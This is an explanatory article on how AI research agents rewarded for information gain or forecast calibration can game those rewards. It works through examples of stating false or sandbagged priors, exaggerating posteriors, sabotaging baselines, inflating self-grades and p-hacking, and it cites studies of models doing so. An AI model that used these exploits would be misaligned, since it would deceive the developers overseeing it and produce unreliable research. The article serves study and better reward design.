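# How research agents can game rewards for information gain and calibration

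## How an agent is paid for learning and for accurate forecasts

Research agents are AI systems that choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. An early example is Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s that studied yeast genes. It chose experiments to distinguish between several competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Most newer agents are built on large language models, and developers often improve them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more frequent.

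An agent's reward can measure success, such as a more accurate model or a stronger drug candidate. It can also measure learning, meaning how far a result moved the agent's beliefs, or foresight, meaning how well the agent's forecast matched what happened. An agent can earn either of these last two rewards without finding out anything worth knowing. Earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called gaming.

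Suppose an agent is testing whether a change to a training recipe (the data, settings and schedule used to train a model) raises the model's accuracy. Based on the literature and earlier runs, the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the change raising accuracy. This is its held belief, the probability it acts on. Its stated belief is the probability it reports to whoever computes the reward, and the reward calculation does not require the two to match.

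### Why not pay for good results

When developers train research agents with reinforcement learning, the reward typically comes from executing the agent's solution, according to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026). For the recipe agent, that would mean rewarding the gain in accuracy, which is sensible if developers only want a better recipe.

Paying an agent only for gains works less well if the developer wants to know whether a change helps. The agent earns nothing from a careful test that finds no gain, and it can earn more by trying five metrics and reporting the most favourable one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes how AI scientist systems can drift into something close to training on the test data if the mechanism that decides which results advance favours good test-set performance. How often agents do this on their own is hard to predict.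 *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to select among results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, meaning they searched for an analysis that gave a significant result.

An agent rewarded for information has no stake in which answer turns out to be right. If it was 90% sure the recipe change would help and the change turns out useless, it has learned a great deal and is rewarded accordingly. The reward also arrives early. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained models to play Twenty Questions, rewarding them for how informative each question was as well as for guessing the answer. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled, but a 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals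 and 1.8 on plants. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, also trained on Twenty Questions and found that the skill carried over to a benchmark of clinical dialogues. These problems have a hidden answer and a limited set of candidates, so the results are only weak evidence about open-ended research.

One reason to reward agents for accurate forecasts is that they forecast poorly. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents stated a range for the score they expected before each run of their own algorithm. The score landed inside the range between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on the experimental arm, and most misses fell below it, meaning the agents expected better results than their code delivered. Their forecasts did not improve over time. Better forecasts would help a developer decide which claims deserve an expensive replication,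 because claims made with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time. But *The Little Scientist* doubts that rewarding accurate predictions is the solution. Agents that made no predictions did no worse at the task, and it argues that scoring predictions from outside would "create a second optimized proxy" with no guaranteed connection to the quality of the work.

### Measuring what a result teaches

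Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves someone. For hypotheses h with probabilities p(h), it is

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

and the unit is the bit (with natural logarithms, the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats). Certainty has an entropy of zero and an even chance has an entropy of one bit. The recipe agent, at 0.9 against 0.1, has 0.469 bits.

An experiment changes the probabilities from a prior, which the agent holds before it sees the result, to a posterior, which it holds afterwards. There are two common ways to put a size on the change. One is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior, and this is the information gain. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, where p(h|y) is the probability of h once the agent has seen result y:

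D = Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)]

This second quantity is Bayesian surprise. It is zero if the result leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward for an automated search through hypotheses on it.

Suppose the agent can choose between a full-scale training run, which settles the question, and a small, cheap run, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The full run removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty. For the small run, Bayes' rule gives the following.

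| Result of the small run | Probability of this result | Belief that the change helps, afterwards | Fall in entropy (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy does not rise | 0.26 | 0.692 | −0.421 | 0.237 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

In the second row, a disappointing result leaves the agent less certain than it was, so its entropy rises and the information gain is negative, even though the agent has learned something. The agent learned more from this result than from the other one, as measured by Bayesian surprise. The two measures can therefore differ for a single result, even in sign.

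On average they agree, and the bottom row is no accident. Write the expected surprise as an average over results y, and split the logarithm:

Expected surprise = Σ p(y) Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(h|y) / p(h)]

= −(expected entropy afterwards) − Σ [Σ p(y) p(h|y)] log₂ p(h)

= (entropy before) − (expected entropy afterwards)

In the second line, the inner sum in square brackets runs over results. The last step replaces it with p(h) because the posteriors, weighted by how often each result comes up, average back to the prior: 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9. This step requires the agent to be honest, because the p(h) inside the logarithm has to be the belief it actually uses to predict the results. If the agent puts some other number there, the posteriors no longer average back to it and the equality fails. *Inference and Optimal Design for Nearest-Neighbour Interaction Models* (2010) makes the same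 split for an experimenter with a given prior, and concludes that the prior's entropy is the same whichever experiment is chosen.

The common value, 0.105 bits for the small run and 0.469 for the full one, is the expected information gain, which equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data. Its use as a criterion for choosing experiments goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls influential. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) explicitly treats it as a function of both the experiment and the prior. For example, the full run has an expected gain of 0.469 bits for an agent that gives the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9, and 1 bit for an agent that gives it 0.5.

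A developer can reward the agent for the expected gain when it proposes the experiment, or for the realised surprise when the result comes in. The realised reward varies widely with the result. With the full run, the recipe agent would earn 0.152 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten. Kriz and colleagues compared expected and realised rewards in training and found that the model learned better from the expected ones.

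### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to its stated probability and what then happened. The most natural rule encourages exaggeration. It sets the reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, as in an example that Neyman works through in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). The recipe agent expects a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it states its honest 0.9, but 0.9 if it claims to be certain.

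A proper scoring rule is one under which the forecaster's expected payment is highest when it states the belief it holds. Two are in wide use. For a stated probability r and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score (in the form where higher is better) is −(r − y)². The log score is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened. For the Brier score, with a held belief of 0.9, the proof takes three lines:

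Expected score = −0.9 (1 − r)² − 0.1 r²

= −(r − 0.9)² − 0.09

which is highest at r = 0.9, where it equals −0.09.

Stating any other probability lowers the agent's expected score by the square of its distance from 0.9. Claiming certainty brings the expected score down to −0.10, and stating 0.5 brings it down to −0.25. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Its expected value for an honest forecaster is the negative of the entropy, here −0.469 bits. Stating some other probability lowers that value by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stated to the held belief, which is 0.531 bits for a stated probability of 0.5. Rewards for forecasts and rewards for information therefore rely on largely the same mathematics.

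Calibration is a looser idea than either score. A forecaster is calibrated if its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on for every other probability. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages those gaps, weighted by bin size. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, with the score of its forecast as the only reward. On 965 further questions, the error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 under the log score and 0.057 under the Brier score. A third proper rule, which puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5, reduced it only to 0.095. Properness determines which report is best, but not how quickly or how well training gets there.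 The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Of the 965 questions, 28.5% resolved as "yes", so a forecaster that answered 28.5% every time would have a calibration error of zero. Its average squared error would be about 0.204, worse than the untrained model's 0.186. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes the general point that a measure based only on bins cannot show whether a forecaster distinguishes likely successes from likely failures. This is a reason to reward agents using a proper score, which reflects both calibration and knowledge. Not every developer uses a textbook rule. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), where tasks include estimating the properties of a heated sample, agents learn from their instructions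 that the penalty is heavy for an interval that is too narrow and misses the truth, but mild for one that is needlessly wide.

All of this assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. In the three lines above, r varies while the 0.9 stays fixed. Turtel and colleagues could rely on this assumption because their questions concerned events such as tariffs and elections, and because a separate resolver settled each question from later news without seeing the forecast. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) meets the assumption in laboratory science by having agents rank candidates by how an experiment will turn out, while an isolated grader holds the measured results.

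Raghu and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are also optimal for agents that forecast their own success, but the proof defines the true probability under a fixed policy, or way of acting. It compares different forecasts the agent could state while holding its behavior constant. The recipe agent states 0.9 and then runs the experiment. If the payment can influence how it runs the experiment, the probability of success is no longer fixed and the proof no longer applies. Even without deliberate interference, a forecast can change the outcome simply by being known, an effect studied in the literature on performative prediction.

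### What the agent controls

Between the question and the reward, a research agent influences the stated prior, which experiment is run, how it is run and how the result is interpreted.

Both kinds of reward depend on the prior the agent states. An agent can state a false prior so that an ordinary result looks surprising. It can also submit a sandbagged forecast, one that deliberately carries less information than the agent has. How much an agent can game the rewards in these ways depends on where the developer gets the prior. Hartmann and colleagues sample both the candidate answers and the likelihoods of each reply from the model they are training, so training can change how the reward is measured as well as how the model behaves. Kriz and colleagues fix a uniform prior over a set list of candidates and take the likelihoods from a separate, larger model, so the model being trained affects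 neither.

An agent that chooses its own experiments can choose ones that are uncertain but worthless, because expected information gain doesn't measure whether a question matters. Learning whether the new recipe beats the old one can carry the same expected information gain as learning whether a given random seed ends in an odd-numbered loss, and the second question is easier to answer.

Conduct covers everything the plan leaves open, such as how long to train the baseline, how many seeds to run, and when to stop. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that naming an action does not fully specify an experiment, because whoever carries it out must choose the intervention or the number of replications if the instruction omits them. They were concerned with efficiency, but an agent can use the same freedom to steer the result toward its forecast. It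 can also forecast failure and then fail on purpose. Something similar can happen without an experiment. When a developer rewards a language model for both correct answers and well-judged confidence, some reward schemes give the model an incentive to answer wrongly with low confidence, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models doing so.

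The research agent often also interprets the result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas, the same data and the same question, and got divergent and often opposite conclusions that aligned with the personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap between the humans' estimates. Most of the analyses were defensible individually. An agent with this much freedom can make the reported result match its forecast without changing the experiment, or report a posterior that has moved further than the evidence warrants.

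### Gaming without intention

An agent can game a reward without intending to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes early cases in which simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident and training then reinforced it. A simulated boat circled, collecting power-ups, and never finished the race. A robot claw hovered in front of a ball, which made a human observer think it had grabbed the ball. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, some of them from systems that satisfied an objective as written but missed its purpose.

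The recipe agent could learn to game its reward in the same way, without ever representing this to itself as a trick. Turtel and colleagues' training method samples eight attempts at each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the recipe test, each time forecasting a gain with probability 0.9, and the change in fact does nothing. Two attempts train the baseline to the end and find no gain, so each has a Brier score of −0.81. The other six happen to stop the baseline early and so find a gain, and each scores −0.01. The average is −0.21. Training therefore strengthens the six attempts with the botched baseline (0.20 above average) and weakens the two sound ones (0.60 below). Over thousands of such tests, the agent would develop a habit of stopping baselines early.

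A search can do the same without any training. If a program generates several hundred experiments and keeps developing the ones with the highest reward, features that inflate the reward will accumulate in the experiments it keeps, even if the model that proposes them never changes. Recent language models also reason their way to exploits. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

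## False priors that make results look surprising

Bayesian surprise is a distance between the agent's prior and posterior beliefs, and the agent states the prior before anyone has evidence to check it against. Suppose the recipe agent believes with probability 0.9 that the change to the training recipe helps, but states a different probability, q. It then does the full training run, which settles whether the change helps.

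### Why honesty earns the least

After the full run, the posterior gives probability 1 to the true hypothesis and 0 to the other one, so only one term survives in the sum that defines Bayesian surprise:

D = 1 × ln [1 / q(true hypothesis)] = −ln q(true hypothesis)

This is the log score with its sign reversed, so a developer who pays for surprise is paying for bad forecasts. Averaging over the hypotheses with the belief the agent holds, p, gives its expected reward:

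Expected surprise = −Σ p(h) ln q(h)

= −Σ p(h) ln p(h) + Σ p(h) ln [p(h) / q(h)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the held belief, which does not depend on the belief the agent states. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stated belief to the held one, is positive unless the two match, so the agent earns the least by stating the belief it holds. The table shows this for the recipe agent, alongside a reward for the fall in entropy.

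| Stated probability that the change helps | Expected surprise (nats) | Fall in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 4.146 | 0.056 |

An honest prior gives a reward of 0.325 nats, which equals the 0.469 bits in the previous section. Feigning ignorance roughly doubles that reward, and claiming to believe the opposite multiplies it by more than six. The reward has no upper limit, because −ln q grows without bound as q approaches zero.

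Training could produce these lies even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Attempts that state 0.88 or 0.92 get slightly more reward on average than attempts that state 0.9, so reinforcement pushes the stated prior away from what the agent believes. It will usually push the prior down, because the change helps nine times in ten, and when it does, the attempts with the lowest stated priors get the most reward.

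Rewarding the fall in entropy creates a different incentive to lie. Once the experiment has settled the question, no entropy remains, so the reward equals the entropy of the stated prior. On a yes-or-no question, the agent maximizes its reward by stating a prior of 0.5, whatever it believes, and the most it can earn is 0.693 nats. An agent whose real prior is 0.5 therefore has no reason to lie. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.1 gains nothing, because both priors have the same entropy.

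If the experiment doesn't settle the question, the effect of a false prior depends on who works out the posterior. If the agent states a false prior and then reports its true posterior, its expected surprise is the experiment's expected information gain plus the same KL(p‖q), which doesn't depend on the experiment. The recipe agent could state a prior of 0.1, run a test that reveals nothing, report a posterior of 0.9 and receive 1.758 nats, over five times what an honest agent expects from the full run.

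A developer can prevent this by computing the posterior from the stated prior with Bayes' rule, which requires knowing how likely each result is under each hypothesis. The agent then gets no reward for a test that reveals nothing. Stating a false prior can still increase the reward for an informative test, though by less. With the 80%-accurate small run, the agent earns 0.073 nats for stating its honest prior, 0.193 for stating 0.5 and 0.132 for stating 0.1.

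Theoretical work on these rewards usually avoids the problem because it treats the prior as part of the reward's definition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) computes every belief by conditioning a fixed prior on what the agent has observed. Like a language model, an agent in this setting can choose what to observe, but it can't misreport its earlier beliefs the way a language model can when it writes down its own prior.

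### How AutoDiscovery searches for surprises

AutoDiscovery, the hypothesis-search system that Agarwal and colleagues built around Bayesian surprise, gets its priors from a language model. The model proposes an experiment on a dataset, predicts its result, writes and debugs the code, and reviews the result. The prediction is the hypothesis. AutoDiscovery prompts the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers. It then adds the experimental result to the prompt and repeats the process the same number of times.

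The program turns these counts into Beta distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. With n answers each time, k₁ of them "true" beforehand and k₂ afterwards, the two distributions are:

Prior: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

Posterior: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. The program computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, but counts a surprise only if the mean crosses 0.5. Suppose n is 10 and the model answers "true" all ten times after seeing the result.

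| "True" answers beforehand | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Divergence (nats) | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.36 | No |
| 3 of 10 | 0.333 | 0.636 | 2.47 | Yes |

The experiment and the final answers are the same in both rows. A model that believed the hypothesis but said "true" only three times before the experiment would make an expected result count as a discovery. Any count from zero to five would have the same effect.

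Surprises then guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which lines of play to examine. Each node is a hypothesis, and the model proposes new ones after reading the chain of experiments that led to that node. A surprise scores 1 and any other result scores 0. The search favours branches where a high share of hypotheses produced surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.

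Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with GPT-4o as the model, 30 answers per belief and a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival search methods and came first on 17 of the datasets. This shows that the tree search is good at finding what surprises GPT-4o. To test whether the findings would also surprise people, the researchers had each hypothesis judged by three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field.

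About 67% of the hypotheses that the system flagged as surprising also surprised the human judges. The figure was 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model directly rated as surprising, 15% for those it rated as interesting and 21% for those it rated as useful. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after a result was therefore a much better way to find hypotheses that surprised people than using its direct ratings. The judges were online recruits who spent a median of 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, so the 67% reflects the reactions of educated readers more than those of specialists. Their ratings of interest and usefulness hardly differed between the four rewards.

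AutoDiscovery uses the surprise reward to choose which branch of the search to expand next. The reward never changes GPT-4o's weights, so it can't reinforce the model for misstating its priors. The risk is that the search keeps returning to places where the model's measured prior was wrong. These include discoveries, but also facts that every specialist knows and GPT-4o does not, and questions where the sampling procedure measured the model's prior incorrectly.

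Agarwal and colleagues found one such misreading themselves. In a February 2026 revision, they explain that yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs, because a model that leans towards "true" tends to answer "true" each time. They now give the model five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and allow it to decline. The revision also replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the change in the mean belief, and the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one.

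Rewarding the change in the mean caps what an agent can gain from a false prior but doesn't remove the incentive to state one. Suppose an experiment will settle whether a modification helps. An agent that believes it will help with probability 0.9 and states probability q expects the mean to move by 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. Its expected reward is 0.18 if it honestly states 0.9, 0.5 if it states 0.5, and 0.9 if it claims to be certain that the modification won't help.

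Even an honest agent could inflate this measure by gathering its evidence in stages. Starting from 0.5, the full run moves the mean by 0.5. Doing the small run first moves it by 0.3, and the full run then moves it by an expected 0.32, for a total of 0.62, although the agent ends up with the same knowledge. The Kullback-Leibler reward is 0.693 nats on either route. Viteri and colleagues compare rewards for belief change, including an absolute measure of this kind, and examine how splitting up the evidence affects the total.

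To make scores comparable between runs, the revision also derives the largest possible change in the mean, which is about 0.70 with a uniform starting distribution and 30 answers each time. An agent reaches this by declining to answer about 25 of the 30 questions beforehand, answering "definitely false" to the other five, and answering "definitely true" to all 30 afterwards. Answering "definitely false" all 30 times beforehand would change the mean by only 0.47, because a firm prior is harder to move. The false prior that scores highest under this rule is therefore weakly held, which may also make it harder to spot.

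### Stale priors

A prior can also be false because it is out of date. Suppose the recipe agent discovers in its twelfth experiment that a slow start to training helps small models, and in its thirtieth it tests the same effect on slightly larger ones. Anyone who knew the earlier result would expect the later one. But AutoDiscovery asks the model for each prior without showing it what the search has already found, so the thirtieth experiment can earn the reward again.

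*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measures how many surprises disappear when a model's priors are updated during the search instead of staying static. Before asking the model for its prior on a new hypothesis, the researchers showed it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and the belief that each experiment had supported. They call the surprise that remains after this update "non-stationary", because the prior changes as the search goes on. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, static priors produced an average of 85.1 surprises. Updating the priors removed 31.8 of these, and the paper concludes that about 37.5% of the original surprises were spurious.

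That percentage is a net figure. Updating the priors removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, where earlier findings had led the model to expect the wrong thing. The estimate also depends on how sensibly the model weighs the earlier findings. A model that gives too much weight to its prompt will treat too many hypotheses as already implied.

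Experts in neuroscience and social science provided a check that doesn't depend on the model. They gave their beliefs about 50 hypotheses in each field after seeing the five most similar earlier findings. Among the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, they judged the earlier findings informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These samples are small, and a finding can be informative about a hypothesis without making its result certain. The paper's appendix on the expert study is still a placeholder, so readers can't tell how many experts took part or what instructions they received. Still, the experts' figures and the model's suggest that a substantial minority of the surprises partly repeated earlier findings.

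To avoid rewarding surprises that come from false priors, Agarwal and colleagues tried rewarding the search only for results that were still surprising under the updated prior. In their follow-up, this barely changed how many such results the search found. In the original design, the reward affects only which branch the program selects. The program then picks at random from hypotheses that the model has already generated for that branch, so a better reward has little influence on which one it tests.

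Changing the search worked better. The new version discards near-duplicates, drops hypotheses on which the updated prior differs from the static one by more than 0.2, and favours hypotheses least similar to earlier ones. In runs of 500 experiments, it found about 41 more non-stationary surprises than the original search, a gain of 30.6%. About half of the gain came from removing duplicates. With these changes in place, the choice of reward again made little difference.

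Part of the gain comes from how it is measured. The filter uses the same model and the same 25 earlier findings that the researchers use to count non-stationary surprises, so it removes hypotheses that probably would not have been counted anyway. A human study of what the new search finds would be stronger evidence. However much of the gain is real, the failed reward swap suggests that correcting the prior in the reward formula may not change much of what an agent tests, because something else in the system determines that.

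### Exaggerated posteriors

An agent can also increase the distance between its prior and posterior by exaggerating the posterior. Suppose the recipe agent honestly states a prior of 0.9 and then does the small run. If accuracy rises, an honest report gets 0.040 nats. If the agent instead reports that it is certain the change doesn't help, it gets ln 10, or 2.303 nats, whatever the run showed. Rewarding the fall in entropy instead would reduce this to 0.325 nats, but the agent would get that for reporting certainty in either direction, including the wrong one.

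Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, acknowledge this weakness in their entropy measure, which can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. They train models to search for documents before answering questions. In training they replaced the entropy measure with the change in the log probability of the correct answer, so that growing certain of a wrong answer lowers the model's reward. They could do this because their training questions come with known answers, which a research agent usually doesn't have, at least until somebody repeats the experiment on a larger scale.

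Models can overreact to evidence even when they aren't rewarded for it. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its answers implied a belief of 0.96. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Its belief fell to 0.51, about what the facts alone would suggest, though balanced evidence should have left it roughly unchanged. AutoDiscovery's Beta formulas, which add the answers from before and after the model sees the evidence, gave 0.74. That overreaction is smaller, but a search would still record a change of 0.22 on evidence that favoured neither side. This is one example with one model, but it shows why a developer should be wary of taking the posterior directly from the model's answers.

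### When a model's own report is its reward

AutoDiscovery does not show what a model would do if training reinforced it for its reports. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler case in which the report is the whole reward. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence.

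The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model gave an answer, and an external measure of the answer's quality set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward.

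Theory predicts that a model will inflate its grade if it can always award itself the maximum of 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Inflating the grade earns at least 1 − r more in the current round and gives up nothing in later rounds, where the maximum will still be available, so it is the better choice in every round, however heavily the model weights future rewards.

Llama's summaries closely matched this prediction. Under self-grading, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do both.

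Only part of that inflation is due to the reward. In the honest condition, where grades earned no reward, they still exceeded the measured quality of the summaries by about 0.55. Part of this gap probably comes from ROUGE, the measure Africa and Ting used, which counts words shared with a reference summary and often gives good paraphrases low scores. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a fairer estimate of what the reward added. On film reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear, grades in the honest condition were either not inflated or slightly too low.

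A reward for surprise gives the model less control than this, because the result also matters. If the recipe agent states a 0.1 probability that the change will help, it earns 2.303 nats when the change helps and 0.105 when it doesn't. The false prior increases the reward as long as the agent is usually right about what will happen, so knowledgeable agents are best placed to exploit it. Agents would probably learn this exploit in training, since even the small models in Africa and Ting's experiments learned to inflate a number within a few hundred rounds. But those models were grading finished answers, and a stated prior would provide a noisier training signal.

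### Beliefs read from inside the model

A developer could read the prior directly from the model instead of asking for it. A language model gives a probability to every word it might write next. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used these probabilities to train models to play Twenty Questions. After each reply, they measured the probability the model gave to the secret word and rewarded the model for any increase in the logarithm of that probability. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% when trained without this reward. Hu and colleagues instead sample a dozen answers with and without the retrieved documents, group those with the same meaning and add up the probabilities in each group.

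Repeated sampling alone doesn't prevent a model from misreporting its priors. If a model learns to say "false" about hypotheses it expects to come true, it will say "false" all 30 times it is asked, and it will also give the word "false" a high probability. Both methods measure what the model tends to say when asked, which may differ from the belief it acts on, depending on how training has changed that tendency.

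Training that compares each attempt with its group's average, as Turtel and colleagues' method does, offers some protection against false priors. In Hu and colleagues' version, the prior comes from a prompt that contains the question and instructions but none of the retrieved documents, so every attempt in a group starts from essentially the same prior. A low prior raises all their rewards equally, and subtracting the average removes the effect. This doesn't work for a prior that the agent writes down in each attempt, because that prior differs between attempts and training can favour the attempts whose false priors raise the reward most.

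The protection fails when a developer compares totals instead of attempts. Suppose two versions of a model both give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the documents, but the first gave it 0.5 beforehand and the second gave it 0.1. The first scores ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588, and the second scores ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197. A developer who selects the version with the higher information gain will keep the second, even though it knew less before reading and no more afterward.

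An agent could also manipulate its beliefs in the middle of a task, because they depend on what it has written so far. Auzina and colleagues reward increases in belief and ignore decreases. If the belief goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the model earns ln 4, or 1.386, but if it first drops to 0.1 and then rises to 0.8, the model earns ln 8, or 2.079. An agent could therefore increase its reward by writing something that makes the answer seem less likely before it collects the evidence. In Twenty Questions this is hard to do on purpose, because the agent doesn't know the secret word, and penalties for long games and repeated questions discourage it further. A research agent, however, knows which hypothesis it is testing. Auzina and colleagues report that training collapsed when they gave the belief reward too much weight, but a collapse can have many causes, so this isn't evidence of the exploit.

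Both teams tested their models against known answers and found that they improved, which would be unlikely if the models had mainly learned to manipulate their own priors. Both also kept a reward for the correct final answer alongside the belief reward. In Hu and colleagues' tests on seven sets of questions, average accuracy was 29.9% with no information reward, 34.6% when it had a weight of 0.6, and 32.0% when it had the same weight as the answer reward. Open research questions have no known final answer, so training on them can't include a reward for getting it right.

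When a simulator controls what the agent sees, the developer can reward the agent without relying on its beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has agents list which answers are still possible before each action. The main reward ignores this list and scores each action by how likely a teacher with the exact belief that follows from the evidence would be to take it. The simulator can compute that belief. Agents trained this way learned to answer or keep working as their own written beliefs implied. No simulator can compute the right prior for an untested training recipe, so in real research somebody other than the agent would have to supply it.

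## Sandbagged forecasts that withhold what the agent knows

An agent can state a false prior to make a single experiment look surprising. It can also withhold knowledge across many forecasts, none of which looks wrong on its own. Suppose the recipe agent tests a long series of changes to the training recipe. From the literature and its earlier runs, it can tell which half of the changes each have a 0.9 probability of helping and which half each have a 0.1 probability. It forecasts 0.5 for all of them. About half of the changes help, so the forecasts are well calibrated, but the developer learns nothing from them about which changes to try.

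An agent has a reason to withhold what it knows from its forecasts if the developer rewards it for calibration alone, for growth in its beliefs, or for beating its own earlier performance.

### Calibrated forecasts without information

In the early 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the mean squared error of a set of forecasts into two parts. Put all the experiments that received the same forecast, c, into one group, and let ȳ be the share of that group that succeeded. Within the group,

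average of (c − y)² = (c − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

mean squared error = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how mixed the results are among experiments with the same forecast, so it is low if the forecaster separates successes from failures. For both, lower is better. These are the recipe agent's long-run values:

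| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration score | Refinement score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (honest) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 and 0.3, swapped for one change in four | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for every change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer who rewards only calibration would prefer the agent that always forecasts 0.5 to the one that forecasts 0.8 and 0.2, even though the second agent's mean squared error is less than half the first's.

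The honest agent and the agent that always forecasts 0.5 score equally well in the long run, but the uninformative agent does better over a limited number of experiments. With twenty changes, ten from each group, the honest agent's ten forecasts of 0.9 often won't come true exactly nine times, and its expected calibration error is about 0.070. The other agent's forecasts form a single group of twenty, where chance deviations partly cancel, so its expected error is about 0.050. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that this happens with every calibration measure known before the one it introduces. Replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the results.

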